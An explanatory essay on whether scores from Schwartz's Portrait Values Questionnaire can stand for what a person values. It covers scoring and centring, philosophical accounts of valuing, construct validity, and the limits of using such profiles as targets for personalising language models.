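# Can a Survey Answer Profile Stand for a Person's Values?

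## What is an answer profile, and what might it stand for?

A values questionnaire is a list of fixed statements or questions, called items, about what matters in life, which people answer on a fixed scale. From one person's answers, a researcher computes a score for each value the questionnaire covers. This set of scores is the person's answer profile. Social scientists mostly analyze many profiles together, to compare countries or generations, or to study how values relate to voting, religion and choice of work. More recently, computer scientists have started to use individual profiles. They treat one person's profile as a description of what that person cares about, and adjust a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) until its replies fit the description. Whether a profile is suitable for this use depends partly on how it is produced.

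### From 57 answers to 19 scores

Much of this work, old and new, relies on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), designed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Suppose a woman called Marta fills in the current long version, which has 57 items. Nine in ten respondents take four to eight minutes, according to Schwartz (2021) in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. Each item describes a hypothetical person in one sentence. "It is important to her to care for nature" is a sample item in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. Other items describe someone who wants to have a good time, or who wants never to annoy anyone. Marta marks how much this person is like her, from 1 (not like me at all) through 2 (not like me), 3 (a little like me), 4 (moderately like me) and 5 (like me) to 6 (very much like me).

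The word "values" does not appear in the items. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain the design in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. Many people may never have put their values into words, but nearly everyone compares themselves with others. Marta judges how much the stranger is like her, which keeps her attention on the one thing she knows about the stranger. If she judged how much she is like the stranger, she might start thinking about her job or her temper and miss the likeness. The scale has four points for likeness and only two for unlikeness because people tend to think it desirable to find values important, so most answers fall on the likeness side, where finer steps are useful.

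Each of the 19 values has three items, and its score is the average of the three answers. If Marta marks 5, 6 and 4 on the three items about nature, her raw score for that value is 5. The researcher does the same for the other 18. Marta reported that a person who cares for nature resembles her, and the researcher makes the small inference that nature is important to her.

### Schwartz's definition and the circle of values

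Schwartz defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance", that guide the life of a person or group. "Transsituational" means that the goal applies at work, at home and in politics. This distinguishes a value such as honesty from an attitude to one tax or one neighbour. It is also why the items mention no setting. Schwartz grants that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and that researchers who want to measure priorities for work or family life have to change the instructions.

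The theory depends more on the other half of the definition, that values vary in importance. Most acts serve some values and work against others. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person but go against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. On this account, the balance among all the values involved guides the act.

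Schwartz arranges the values in a circle according to these conflicts. Neighbours on the circle, such as stimulation and hedonism, are goals that a person can pursue in the same action. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually pull against each other. Two broad oppositions sum up the circle:

- openness to change (independence, novelty) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition);
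- self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (care for people close by, for people in general and for nature).

The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, and researchers divide it into as many values as they need. The older theory has ten values and the refined one 19, so the length of Marta's profile depends on how finely the circle is divided, not on how many things she cares about. Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the theorized order. This pattern across many people's answers need not appear in any one person's.

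### Other ways of asking

Marta can mark 5 for both stimulation and security on this form, but a ranking would make her put one above the other, even if she preferred to leave them level. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach gave respondents two lists of 18 abstract values each and had them put each list in order, from most to least important. A ranking records only the order, so a person who cares strongly about all 18 values and a person who cares mildly about all 18 can hand in the same sheet. Ratings also record how much a person cares about each value, and a researcher can still work out priorities from them. Schwartz also objected that Rokeach's lists left out tradition and power and were too abstract for respondents with little schooling.

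His own earlier questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, also had the second problem. Respondents rated abstract terms such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives. But it offered one answer that the PVQ lacks, a score of −1 for "opposed to my values". On the PVQ, someone indifferent to wealth and someone who despises it may both mark "not like me at all".

The World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, relies largely on opinion questions, though some rounds have also included a ten-item PVQ. *Inglehart's values*, from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, lists some of the questions that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart used to build a scale from traditional to secular-rational values: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion can ever be justified, and how proud the respondent is of their nationality. Such questions are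 concrete, and people know what they are answering. But it is hard to infer values from the answers, because different values can lead to the same opinion. Schwartz makes this point about another of Inglehart's scales, on which respondents choose among goals for their country. A person who picks free speech may be tolerant of others, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Economic conditions also affect the answers. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people classified as materialists changed substantially, and whether it rose or fell depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high.

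Wording can change a profile even within one tradition. The European Social Survey, which covers some thirty countries every two years, used a 21-item form of the PVQ in its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item form that replaces it from round 12 (2025–26). Each new item begins "It is important to this person", and all but the one on tradition are a single sentence. The old items had two sentences each and came in a male and a female version. The old item on following rules described someone who believes that people should do what they're told. The new one reads "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations." The old item is largely about how people in general ought to behave, while the new one is about one's own conduct, so a respondent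 could resemble one of these people and not the other.

The developers also added the word "now" to the instructions after refugees from Ukraine asked in trial interviews whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are today. Sommer and colleagues warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay much the same, but had no data to check this when they wrote. The new form can still produce 19 scores, though 18 of them are now based on a single item each.

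### Centring

Before they compare people, researchers usually transform the raw scores once more. They take the person's average over all the values and subtract it from each score. If r is the raw score on one value and m is the person's own average, the centred score is r − m. Suppose that Marta's average is 4.2. Her raw 5 for nature then becomes +0.8. (On the 57-item form it makes no difference whether m is the average of the 19 scores or of the 57 answers, because every value has three items. On the old 21-item form universalism has three items and the other nine values have two, so the two averages can differ a little, and the standard instructions use the items.)

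Two more respondents, Ines and Jonas, and a questionnaire with only three values are enough to show the effect.

| | Nature | Security | Achievement | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, raw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Jonas, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ines, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Jonas, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ines and Jonas have identical centred profiles. Both put nature first and achievement last, with equal gaps between scores. Centring preserves the order and the gaps, whereas a ranking would preserve only the order. For example, raw scores of 6, 5 and 1 have the same order as Ines's but centre to +2, +1 and −3. Centring removes the overall level of the ratings. Ines found the achiever "moderately like me", and her 4 became −1. Jonas gave the same answer about the nature lover, and his 4 became +1. The centred profiles alone don't show that Ines rated everything two points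 higher than Jonas.

A negative centred score therefore does not mean that a person rejects the value. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, reports raw and centred scores for 121 participants. Their mean raw score for hedonism was 4.31 out of 6, well on the "like me" side of the scale, but their mean centred score was −0.12. For self-direction, the raw mean was 4.86 and the centred mean was +0.42.

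Centred scores also depend on one another, because one person's scores always add up to zero. Suppose Jonas answers again a month later and gives nature 4, as before, but now also gives 4 to security and achievement. His centred score for nature drops from +1 to 0, although he has not changed his mind about nature. For this reason, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether talking to language models shifts people's value priorities, reports uncentred means next to the centred ones.

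Researchers centre scores for two reasons. The first is that people use answer scales differently. Schwartz notes that some respondents rate most values as highly important, some stay near the middle, and some give high marks to only a few. If Ines is simply a generous marker, her raw 4 for achievement does not mean the same thing as Jonas's raw 4 for nature, and comparing them would mislead. The second reason comes from the theory. If people act on the balance among competing values, researchers should relate their behaviour to their relative scores. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centred scores for both reasons when researchers compare people's priorities or correlate single values with something else. It recommends raw scores for some other analyses, such as a regression with several values as predictors, where the method itself corrects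 for scale use.

Neither reason shows that the level is always noise. Ines may really care more than Jonas about all three things. Someone who rates generously and someone with many strong commitments can give the same ratings, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from the ratings alone, and centring the ratings means deciding to treat them alike.

A score is also easier to interpret when we know what is typical. Across the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the median of the group averages was +0.79 for caring about people close by, −0.11 for nature and −1.40 for power over others. Marta's +0.8 for nature is therefore fairly distinctive, though the same score for caring would be unremarkable. The comparison is rough, because most of the groups were convenience samples and Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to present the figures as norms.

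### Four roles for a profile

Other people can now use Marta's scores. A career counsellor notices her low score for stimulation and asks whether routine work would suit her. The counsellor is treating the profile as evidence of her values, and Marta can correct the reading if it is wrong. A conservation charity writes to everyone with a high score for nature because it expects them to donate. The charity is using the profile as a predictor of answers and acts, and can judge it by the donations.

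Suppose that Marta's housing cooperative votes on felling an old tree while she is travelling, and the chair, who has seen her scores, counts her as a vote against. The profile is then a substitute, because the chair uses it in place of her own vote. Finally, the company behind her chatbot might adjust its replies so that advice about a new job gives weight to nature and little to excitement. In that case the profile is an alignment target, which means that someone trains or steers an AI system to match it, or grades the system against it.

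A profile that is good enough for one of these purposes may not be good enough for another. Marta may donate nothing to the charity because she is short of money or volunteers on Saturdays instead, even if the counsellor is right about her values. Her profile would then be sound evidence of what she values but a poor predictor of her donations. Accurate predictions would not show that the scores had captured her values either, since a list of last year's donors might predict donations just as well without measuring values.

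Using a profile to replace a person, rather than to predict their answers, raises issues beyond accuracy. Even if the chair guesses absent members' votes correctly nine times out of ten, he has no authority to cast them. His guesses also ignore how the meeting might have changed a member's vote. If Marta had attended, she might have learned that the tree was rotten and voted to fell it.

Speaking for someone can also require information that prediction does not. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month. A language model then estimated their PVQ answers from the chats and, separately, replied to value-laden prompts as each participant would. The estimates agreed moderately with the participants' own answers at the level of whole values, but were too high for self-direction and too low for tradition. Participants accepted the replies most readily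 when the model matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it. A centred profile leaves out the person's average answer, which is the closest thing to overall strength in the PVQ, although a high average is not the same as strong feeling in a sentence.

Suppose next that Marta signs a form letting the chair vote for her according to her scores. The profile is now a legitimate substitute for her in the cooperative, but that does not mean the advice she receives should also follow it. She may be asking the chatbot about the new job because she suspects that she is too cautious, and replies that fit her profile would be just as cautious.

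A profile can succeed as an alignment target while its other three roles stay untested. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses centred PVQ scores to steer models so that the priorities in their replies reflect the user's profile. It states that predicting users' choices is not its aim. A close match on its measure shows only that the text of the replies fits the profile's 19 scores. We would need other evidence to learn whether the scores are right about Marta, whether she would choose as a reply suggests, or whether she would let it speak for her, and only Marta could provide some of that evidence.

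## What is it for a person to value something?

Whether Marta's scores are right about her depends on what it is for her to value nature. It could be a matter of what she wants, what she judges to be good, what she feels, or what she counts as a reason when she makes up her mind. Philosophers have defended each of these answers. Usually they go together, because someone who judges nature worth protecting tends to care about it and to give it some weight. They come apart in three invented people:

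- Anton is a gambling addict. He craves it every evening, often gives in, and wishes the craving would go away.
- Lena thinks opera is one of the great human achievements. It leaves her cold, she never goes, and she doesn't miss it.
- Tomas has worked for a conservation group every Saturday for twenty years. He stopped believing in its cause some time ago but still turns up.

Suppose Anton, Lena and Tomas each answer a survey item written for them in the usual form. Anton's describes a man to whom it is important to gamble, Lena's a woman to whom opera is important, and Tomas's a man to whom it is important to work to protect nature. All three mark "very much like me". Anton recognizes his own evenings in the description, Lena is sure that opera matters, and Tomas thinks of his Saturdays.

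### Valuing something and its being valuable

In *Interdisciplinary Value Theory*, Steinert (2023) draws on the philosophers William Frankena and Reinhard Pauls to distinguish three uses of the word "value." "This film has artistic value" is about the worth of the film. "I have my values" is about the standards by which someone judges films and much else. "I value this film" is about the speaker's attitude. Marta's answers to a questionnaire can show that she values nature, but even a flawless profile of her values wouldn't show that nature is worth valuing.

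The distinction between valuing a thing and its being a value holds even for philosophers who explain value through attitudes. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) proposes roughly that a thing is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. People answer questionnaires under ordinary conditions. They may be misinformed or may never have come across the thing, so they can value something that is not a value and fail to value something that is. Lewis's definition also relies on the attitude of valuing, which he had to explain separately.

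### Wanting to want

A person can want something without valuing it, so the simplest account, that to value something is to want it, fails. Anton is one counterexample, and *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) gives two more. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both see no good in the act at all, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

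Lewis kept the idea that valuing is a kind of wanting, but he held that to value something is to desire to desire it, as Zhang summarizes the view in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*. On this view, Anton does not value gambling, because he wishes he didn't want to gamble. Lena values opera if she wishes it moved her, even though she has never enjoyed a performance, but not if she is content to leave it to others. Tomas values his conservation work only if he would like his old enthusiasm back.

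On this account, "very much like me" is evidence of valuing only if the respondent has considered what she would like to want, and not just what she wants. The item's wording doesn't require this. Anton's answer shows his desire but not his wish to be rid of it.

Harry Frankfurt's theory also has two levels of desire, but it requires more at the upper one. In an example of his that Watson retells, a man is curious about what it is like to crave heroin. He would like to have the craving, but he may not want to act on it. He desires to desire heroin, so Lewis's formula, taken literally, implies that he values heroin, which seems wrong. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms for such cases in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person's will is the desire that leads them to act, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will. The curious man has no such volition about his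 craving. Frankfurt was explaining what persons and free will are, but his theory also suggests that to value something is to endorse one's desire for it, by wanting that desire to move one to act.

Anton does not value gambling on this account either, and Lena has no desire for opera that she could endorse. But Tomas does want to turn up on Saturdays, and he may be glad that this desire moves him, because the work keeps him fit and he likes the company. If so, he endorses the desire, and his answer "very much like me" is true even though he no longer believes in the cause. If he has never considered whether he wants to be moved in this way, the same answer is evidence only of a habit. He has no place on the form to say which is the case.

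Watson doubts that levels of desire can explain what makes a desire a person's own. Anton's wish to be free of his craving is itself a desire, and we still don't know why it is Anton's own and the craving is not. Frankfurt had foreseen this difficulty and argued that a person can commit himself decisively to one desire, after which no question remains about what he wants at still higher levels. Watson finds this arbitrary, because it ends the series without explaining why the commitment makes the desire the person's own. He also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes deliberation. People usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on, and they often come to value things they had never wanted before.

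### Judging something to be good

Watson distinguishes wants that come from judging something to be good from wants that come from hunger, fear or anger, which can persist whatever the person thinks of their object. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that the person would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He concedes that it is something of a fiction that most people have such a worked-out conception, but he thinks we all have some long-term aims and some principles we are willing to defend.

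On this account, the answer "very much like me" is evidence that a person values something if it reports a judgement that the thing is good. But Watson points out that a desire can temporarily influence what a person is inclined to call good. Anton might sincerely say at the casino door that gambling matters to him, then sincerely deny it the next morning. His rating alone does not show whether he was calm when he gave it.

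A survey answer also does not show whether it comes from judgement or upbringing. Watson describes someone who was brought up to think that people should never divorce and is still averse to it, despite no longer seeing any reason to stay married. People with such attitudes often express them in moral language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them, but Watson denies that this means they value what they were brought up to want. Tomas may likewise talk about nature as a duty and feel guilty when he stays in bed on a Saturday, but on Watson's account this does not show that he values nature. If he is nevertheless glad to be moved by his habit, his "very much like me" is true on the endorsement account and false on Watson's. The two accounts do not differ over what Tomas wants or believes, so learning more about him would not settle whether his answer is true.

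Lena is a problem for Watson's view because she makes the judgement but does not care. Watson did see some connection between judgement and motivation. He wrote that if a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act in appropriate circumstances, this would count against its being that person's evaluation at all. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports that by 1987 Watson thought his earlier work had conflated valuing with judging good, which "has no invariable connection with motivation".

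Other philosophers, including Michael Smith in his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, have defended a closer connection. Smith asks how deliberation could lead to action if someone could conclude that an option was desirable and then not care. He accepts that the connection can fail in people who are exhausted, ill or in despair, but regards them as irrational to that extent. Lena does not seem irrational, and Kubala holds that she need not be. People have limited time and feeling, and can judge far more things valuable than they can ever value.

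Smith and Kubala may be talking about different judgements. Smith's argument concerns judgements about what it would be desirable for the person to do. Lena's judgement that opera is magnificent doesn't commit her to thinking that she should go tonight. Zhang describes a similar case, in which a music lover comes to think that death metal is good but decides that the concerts aren't worth the headaches. The portrait items are meant to elicit the more personal judgement, since they are about what is important *to her*. But a respondent like Lena can still read "important to her" as "important in her opinion".

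These accounts agree that Anton does not value gambling, because the example stipulates that he rejects the craving, but a researcher who met him could not be so sure. Savulescu and Foddy hold in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* that addictive desires are simply strong, regular appetites, and that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. When a real gambler says that he hates gambling, he may be reporting a considered judgement, but he may also be ashamed after a bad night or saying what he thinks the researcher wants to hear.

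### Belief, emotion and reasons together

Samuel Scheffler, as Kubala sets out his view, requires four things of someone who values something for its own sake:

- a belief that it is good or worthy;
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, depending on how it fares;
- a disposition to experience these emotions as appropriate;
- a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

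Someone who values opera in this sense believes it is worthwhile, is elated by a great finale, is disappointed when bad weather stops a performance, doesn't find that disappointment silly, and lets opera affect her plans. Lena has only the belief, so she does not value opera. Anton has strong emotions about gambling but neither approves of them nor thinks gambling is good. Tomas may feel guilt and plan his week around Saturdays, but he lacks the belief.

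The answer "very much like me" is probably better evidence that a person believes something matters than of the other parts of valuing it. A respondent can say that opera matters without recalling whether it has ever upset or delighted her. Two people could also give the same answer, one by consulting her opinions and the other by consulting her feelings, and the score would not show the difference.

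Kubala accepts the last three conditions but denies that valuing something requires the belief that it is valuable. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching the matches in pubs and learning about the German players. He is disappointed when Germany loses the final, and he thinks his disappointment is fitting. When someone asks whether football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

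A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael really values the excitement of the tournament, which he does believe to be good because it brings people together. We could check this by seeing whether he still watches football after the tournament ends. Rafael might also believe, without realizing it, that football is good. But the only evidence for this belief would be his emotions and behaviour, and Kubala argues that these would then explain why we say he values football, while the belief would add nothing.

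Rafael would probably mark "not like me" on an item about the importance of football. On Scheffler's view, that answer would be correct, because Rafael lacks the belief that valuing requires. On Kubala's view, it would be wrong about what Rafael values, though it would accurately report his opinion of football. Low scores are therefore as open to different readings as high ones. Kubala's view also implies that Tomas may still value protecting nature, whatever he now says about the cause, if he is sad when a developer drains the marsh he used to tend and the sadness seems fitting to him.

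### A policy for deliberation

In *Valuing and the Will*, Bratman connects valuing with policies about what to treat as a reason. Just as a person can have a policy of not answering email on Sundays, she can have a policy of giving weight to certain things whenever she decides what to do. This helps explain how valuing something can differ from judging it worthwhile. Someone may think that opera, gardening and football are all worthwhile but have time for only one. If she settles on gardening and plans around it, she seems to value it in a way that she does not value the others, although she ranks none of them above the rest.

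Anton can have a policy of giving his craving no weight, even if he often breaks it. Lena gives opera no weight in planning her own life, but if she sat on the town council and made a point of considering the opera house whenever the budget came up, she would have a policy in favour of opera. On Scheffler's account, she would still lack the emotions that valuing it requires. Tomas has a policy if he deliberately keeps his Saturdays free for the work, but only a habit if he just finds himself at the gate with a spade every week.

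On a policy account, answering "very much like me" would be evidence that the respondent is committed to giving something weight in their decisions. The answer might not show how long they have had that commitment. Someone who resolved this morning to care more about nature might give the same rating as someone who has taken it into account for decades. A person without the policy might also give that rating, because people can approve of giving something weight without doing so when they decide.

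### Tastes, opinions and personality traits

Watson's discussion of appetites suggests a way to tell values from tastes. People who value good food do so partly because they get hungry. They would think it a loss if their hunger disappeared and tasteless capsules nourished them instead. Someone who merely has a taste for ice cream might not mind losing that taste, as long as the craving disappeared too.

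The boundary is gradual, as Zhang shows with three people eating ice cream sandwiches in the same shop. All three think the sandwiches are good, for the same reasons, and want to eat one. Peta wants hers because her friends have bet that she would eat one, and she would rarely buy one otherwise. Peter comes every Sunday because he finds them delicious. Petra studies desserts and the culture behind them, considers herself a connoisseur, and would feel a great loss if she had to stop. Zhang calls Petra's attitude "thick valuing" because it helps make her who she is. A survey item on whether ice cream sandwiches are good would not distinguish her from Peta.

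An opinion usually concerns a narrower question, such as whether the town should subsidize its opera house, and people with different values can hold the same opinion. A personality trait is a tendency to behave or feel in a certain way, whether or not the person approves of it. Anton may be impulsive and wish he were not, and a timid person may value adventure highly. Anton answered his item as if it were about a trait, since he compared his behaviour with the stranger's. To prevent this, the items describe what is important to someone instead of what that person does, but a respondent can still infer the behaviour and compare it with their own.

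### What psychologists mean by guiding principles

According to Steinert (2023), psychologists mostly take values to be broad motivational goals, guiding principles or abstract ideals that people consider important. This overlaps with the philosophers' subject, but Steinert notes in the chapter *A Bridge Between Disciplines* that psychologists study valuing, meaning what people find valuable and why, while philosophers are mainly concerned with the nature of value itself. The psychologists' description leaves open most of the disagreements between the accounts of valuing. A goal is something that moves a person, as gambling moves Anton. A principle is something a person judges or decides by, which is closer to Watson's and Bratman's accounts. An ideal may be something a person only wishes to be moved by. Schwartz's definition of values as goals that vary in importance does not settle which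 of these makes a goal important to someone.

Psychologists and philosophers also draw different distinctions. Schwartz distinguishes values by their content, so seeking security is a different value from seeking excitement. Watson argues that we cannot tell from the content of a desire whether the person values what she wants. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished, but she wants the same thing each time. The two views are compatible. A questionnaire can correctly classify Tomas's answer under nature without showing whether he values nature.

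The lowest point on the answer scale does not separate indifference from contempt, and it can also hide whether a person gives something a little weight or none. Watson contrasts a man who chooses celibacy although he sees some good in sex with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Both might choose the lowest answer for sensual pleasure, though only the first gives it any weight.

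Philosophers also think people can value particular things, such as a friendship, an activity or the Icelandic sagas. Values questionnaires measure general goals, so a man devoted to one friend and a man devoted to friendship in general may get the same score. Steinert adds that psychologists rarely separate moral values from others, although moral values may motivate people in a special way. Marta might rate nature highly because she loves walking in the woods, or because she thinks it is wrong to destroy them. Only the second reason would clearly apply to a forest she will never visit.

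### What a questionnaire would have to detect

Each account requires evidence that a rating of likeness alone does not provide. The table gives example questions that a researcher might start with.

| Account of valuing | What the questionnaire would have to detect | A question that would come closer |
|---|---|---|
| Desiring to desire | A wish to want the thing, whether or not the person wants it now | If you could choose how much you wanted this, would you want it more, less or as much as now? |
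| Endorsing a desire | A desire, and a wish that this desire should lead to action | When this moves you to act, do you want it to? |
| Judging good | A considered judgement that does not merely reflect a passing desire or upbringing | What would you say in its defence to someone who thought it worthless? |
| Belief, emotion and reasons | All four of Scheffler's conditions | Is it good? When did it last upset or please you? Did that feeling seem right? What did you do about it? |
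| Policy for deliberation | A lasting commitment to give the thing weight | Do you make a point of considering this when you decide, and do you mean to continue? |

Some of these questions would separate the invented respondents quickly. Anton would say he would choose to want gambling less, and Lena would have trouble remembering when opera last upset her. Tomas might say he wants his habit to move him but offer no defence of the cause. But to find out whether a judgement survives a change of mood or a policy lasts, the researcher would have to ask again on another day.

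Even then, self-report may not be enough if Kubala is right. Rafael did not realize that he had come to value football until someone pointed out how he had been behaving, so asking him for his considered opinion before then would have produced the wrong answer. Kubala suggests observing him after the tournament to see whether he still watches matches and still cares who wins.

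## What would make a values questionnaire a valid measure?

A questionnaire is valid to the degree that it measures the attribute it claims to measure. Some tests can easily be checked against an outcome. An employer who wants to know whether a wooden-block puzzle identifies good workers can compare puzzle scores with later output, without needing to know what the puzzle measures. No comparable standard exists for how much Marta values nature. Her donations are not a reliable standard because she may be short of money, and neither are her friends' opinions, since they may know less about how much she values nature than she does.

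Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the standard procedure for such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They called the unobserved attribute a construct. The researcher supposes that people differ in it, works out what else should be true if they do, and checks whether it is.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) A test of academic ambition might give the same result. But the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern would be odd for a test of ambition, so it supports the anxiety interpretation. Cronbach and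 Meehl called the laws that connect a construct with other attributes and with observable facts its "nomological network". They held that we learn what anxiety is by working out these laws.

### Validating the PVQ step by step

Researchers begin by defining the construct. Schwartz derived his original ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the individual organism, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. He defined power as social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources. Based on its place in his circle of values, he predicted that people who value power also tend to value achievement and care less about the welfare of others.

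The 40-item PVQ, a forerunner of the form Marta filled in, has three items about power. They describe someone who wants to be rich, someone who wants to be in charge, and someone who always wants to make the decisions. Together they cover power over both resources and people.

If the three items express one value, people who mark one of them high should tend to mark the others high. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that would account for the correlations among many answers. In the confirmatory version, they state beforehand which items belong together and test whether the data fit. But items can correlate strongly without covering the whole value. Three rewordings of "he wants to be rich" would correlate almost perfectly and not measure authority at all, which is why Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency among items may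 lower validity.

Researchers then compare the scores with evidence from outside the questionnaire. An early scale of attitudes to the church gave different scores for church members and people who never went. Similar scores for the two groups would have cast doubt on the scale. A perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because some people attend without enthusiasm and some believers stay at home. Similarly, a valid score for how much someone values nature should have some relation to conduct, but it should not perfectly predict who recycles.

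When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, in the measure researchers compared it with, or in the theory. A single weak correlation doesn't show which of these needs revising.

Validation should estimate how valid a questionnaire is, rather than simply certify it as valid. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. The true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few psychologists follow the advice to quantify validity in this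 way, and concludes that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Scores that mix distinct values

The 40-item PVQ did poorly at the clustering step. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013) tested it on two samples of German students, 395 and 321 people. Schwartz had developed the questionnaire himself. The model with ten values, each with its own items, fitted badly, and the software flagged 78 places where the model might be wrong.

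One of the problems was the item about being rich. Its average correlation with the other two power items was 0.25 in both samples, but with the achievement items it was 0.37 in one and 0.44 in the other. When Saris and colleagues let the item count towards achievement as well, its link to power nearly disappeared. The students apparently saw wealth as a kind of success rather than power.

Two people with the same power score can therefore want different things. Suppose Ines marks 6 for being rich and 2 for each of the other two items, while Jonas marks 2 for being rich and 4 for each of the others. Both score 10/3, or about 3.3, but Ines wants money and has no wish to give orders, while Jonas is the opposite.

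Other values also split into narrower ones. Two of the four items for tradition were about humility, and they correlated only about 0.3 with the other two. Universalism, which combined concern for all people with concern for nature, split into social equality and preserving nature, while its item about listening to people who are different was grouped with benevolence. Saris and colleagues proposed replacing the ten values with 15 narrower ones, and suggested that the narrower scores might also predict conduct better. They tested this for preserving nature by asking a sample of students ten environmental questions, such as whether they had signed a petition or would pay more to protect the environment. Preserving nature correlated more strongly than universalism with the answers to all ten, but the differences were only 0.01 to 0.08, and the students were reporting their own conduct.

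The two samples were narrow, but Saris and colleagues kept only corrections that both samples supported, and they cite similar results from broader samples in several countries.

Schwartz's theory treats the circle of values as a continuum, so an item near the boundary between two neighbouring values may well group with either one. Power and achievement are neighbours, so the wealth item's shift is easier to explain than if it had grouped with benevolence, on the other side of the circle. The ten scores failed as separate measures, but the order of the circle held up. However, a theory with movable boundaries can accommodate many failures of this kind, and humility's weak link with tradition is a bigger problem for it than the wealth item.

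The 19-value form gives nature, humility and wealth their own scores, so Marta's score for nature does not include her views on equality. The older forms combine the two in one score. The newest European Social Survey form measures most values with only one item each, so nobody can check whether items for the same value cluster together.

### Does the value cause the answer?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, the focus on correlations misses what validity is.

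If a questionnaire asked people how often their grandparents went to church, the answers would probably correlate with how much people value tradition, and with much else that goes with valuing it. But if Marta stopped valuing tradition tomorrow, her answers would stay the same. So on the causal account, unlike the older view, the questionnaire does not measure how much she values tradition, however strong its correlations are.

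For the PVQ to pass this test, several things would have to be true of values:

- People differ in how important nature is to them, and this is a fact about them and not something the form creates.
- These differences lead them to mark the items differently. If nature mattered less to Marta, she would find the nature lover less like her.
- The same attribute does this work in different respondents.
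- If researchers use centred scores, the attribute they claim to measure is importance relative to the person's other values, because a centred score can change when only the other answers do.

The cases of Anton, Lena and Tomas show why the third condition is hard to meet. All three answered "very much like me", but Anton did so because of a craving, Lena because of a judgement and Tomas because of a habit. If respondents to a real item differ in this way, a difference between two scores may not reflect a difference in the amount of any one thing. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because the average reflects the same mixture of causes.

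Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how an attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For the PVQ, this would mean finding out what people do between reading a portrait and marking a number. The trial interviews with Ukrainian refugees for the new European form did some of this. A researcher could also ask respondents to think aloud, and count how many compare behaviour even though the item is about importance.

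Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take tests, so the two camps differ less over methods than this suggests. A defender of the older view could accept the causal definition of validity and still argue that a network of correlations is often our best evidence that a questionnaire is valid in that sense, since we cannot directly check whether Marta's valuing exists. That seems right, but the grandparents' questionnaire shows why correlations should not be the only evidence. An interview study could reveal a mixture of causes that a tidy factor analysis would miss.

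### Statistics in place of theory

Cronbach and Meehl admitted that validation persuades only people who accept the theory behind it. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test is valid may convince the first that it isn't. Similarly, someone who holds Watson's view of valuing can accept every correlation in the PVQ literature and still deny that the questionnaire measures what people value.

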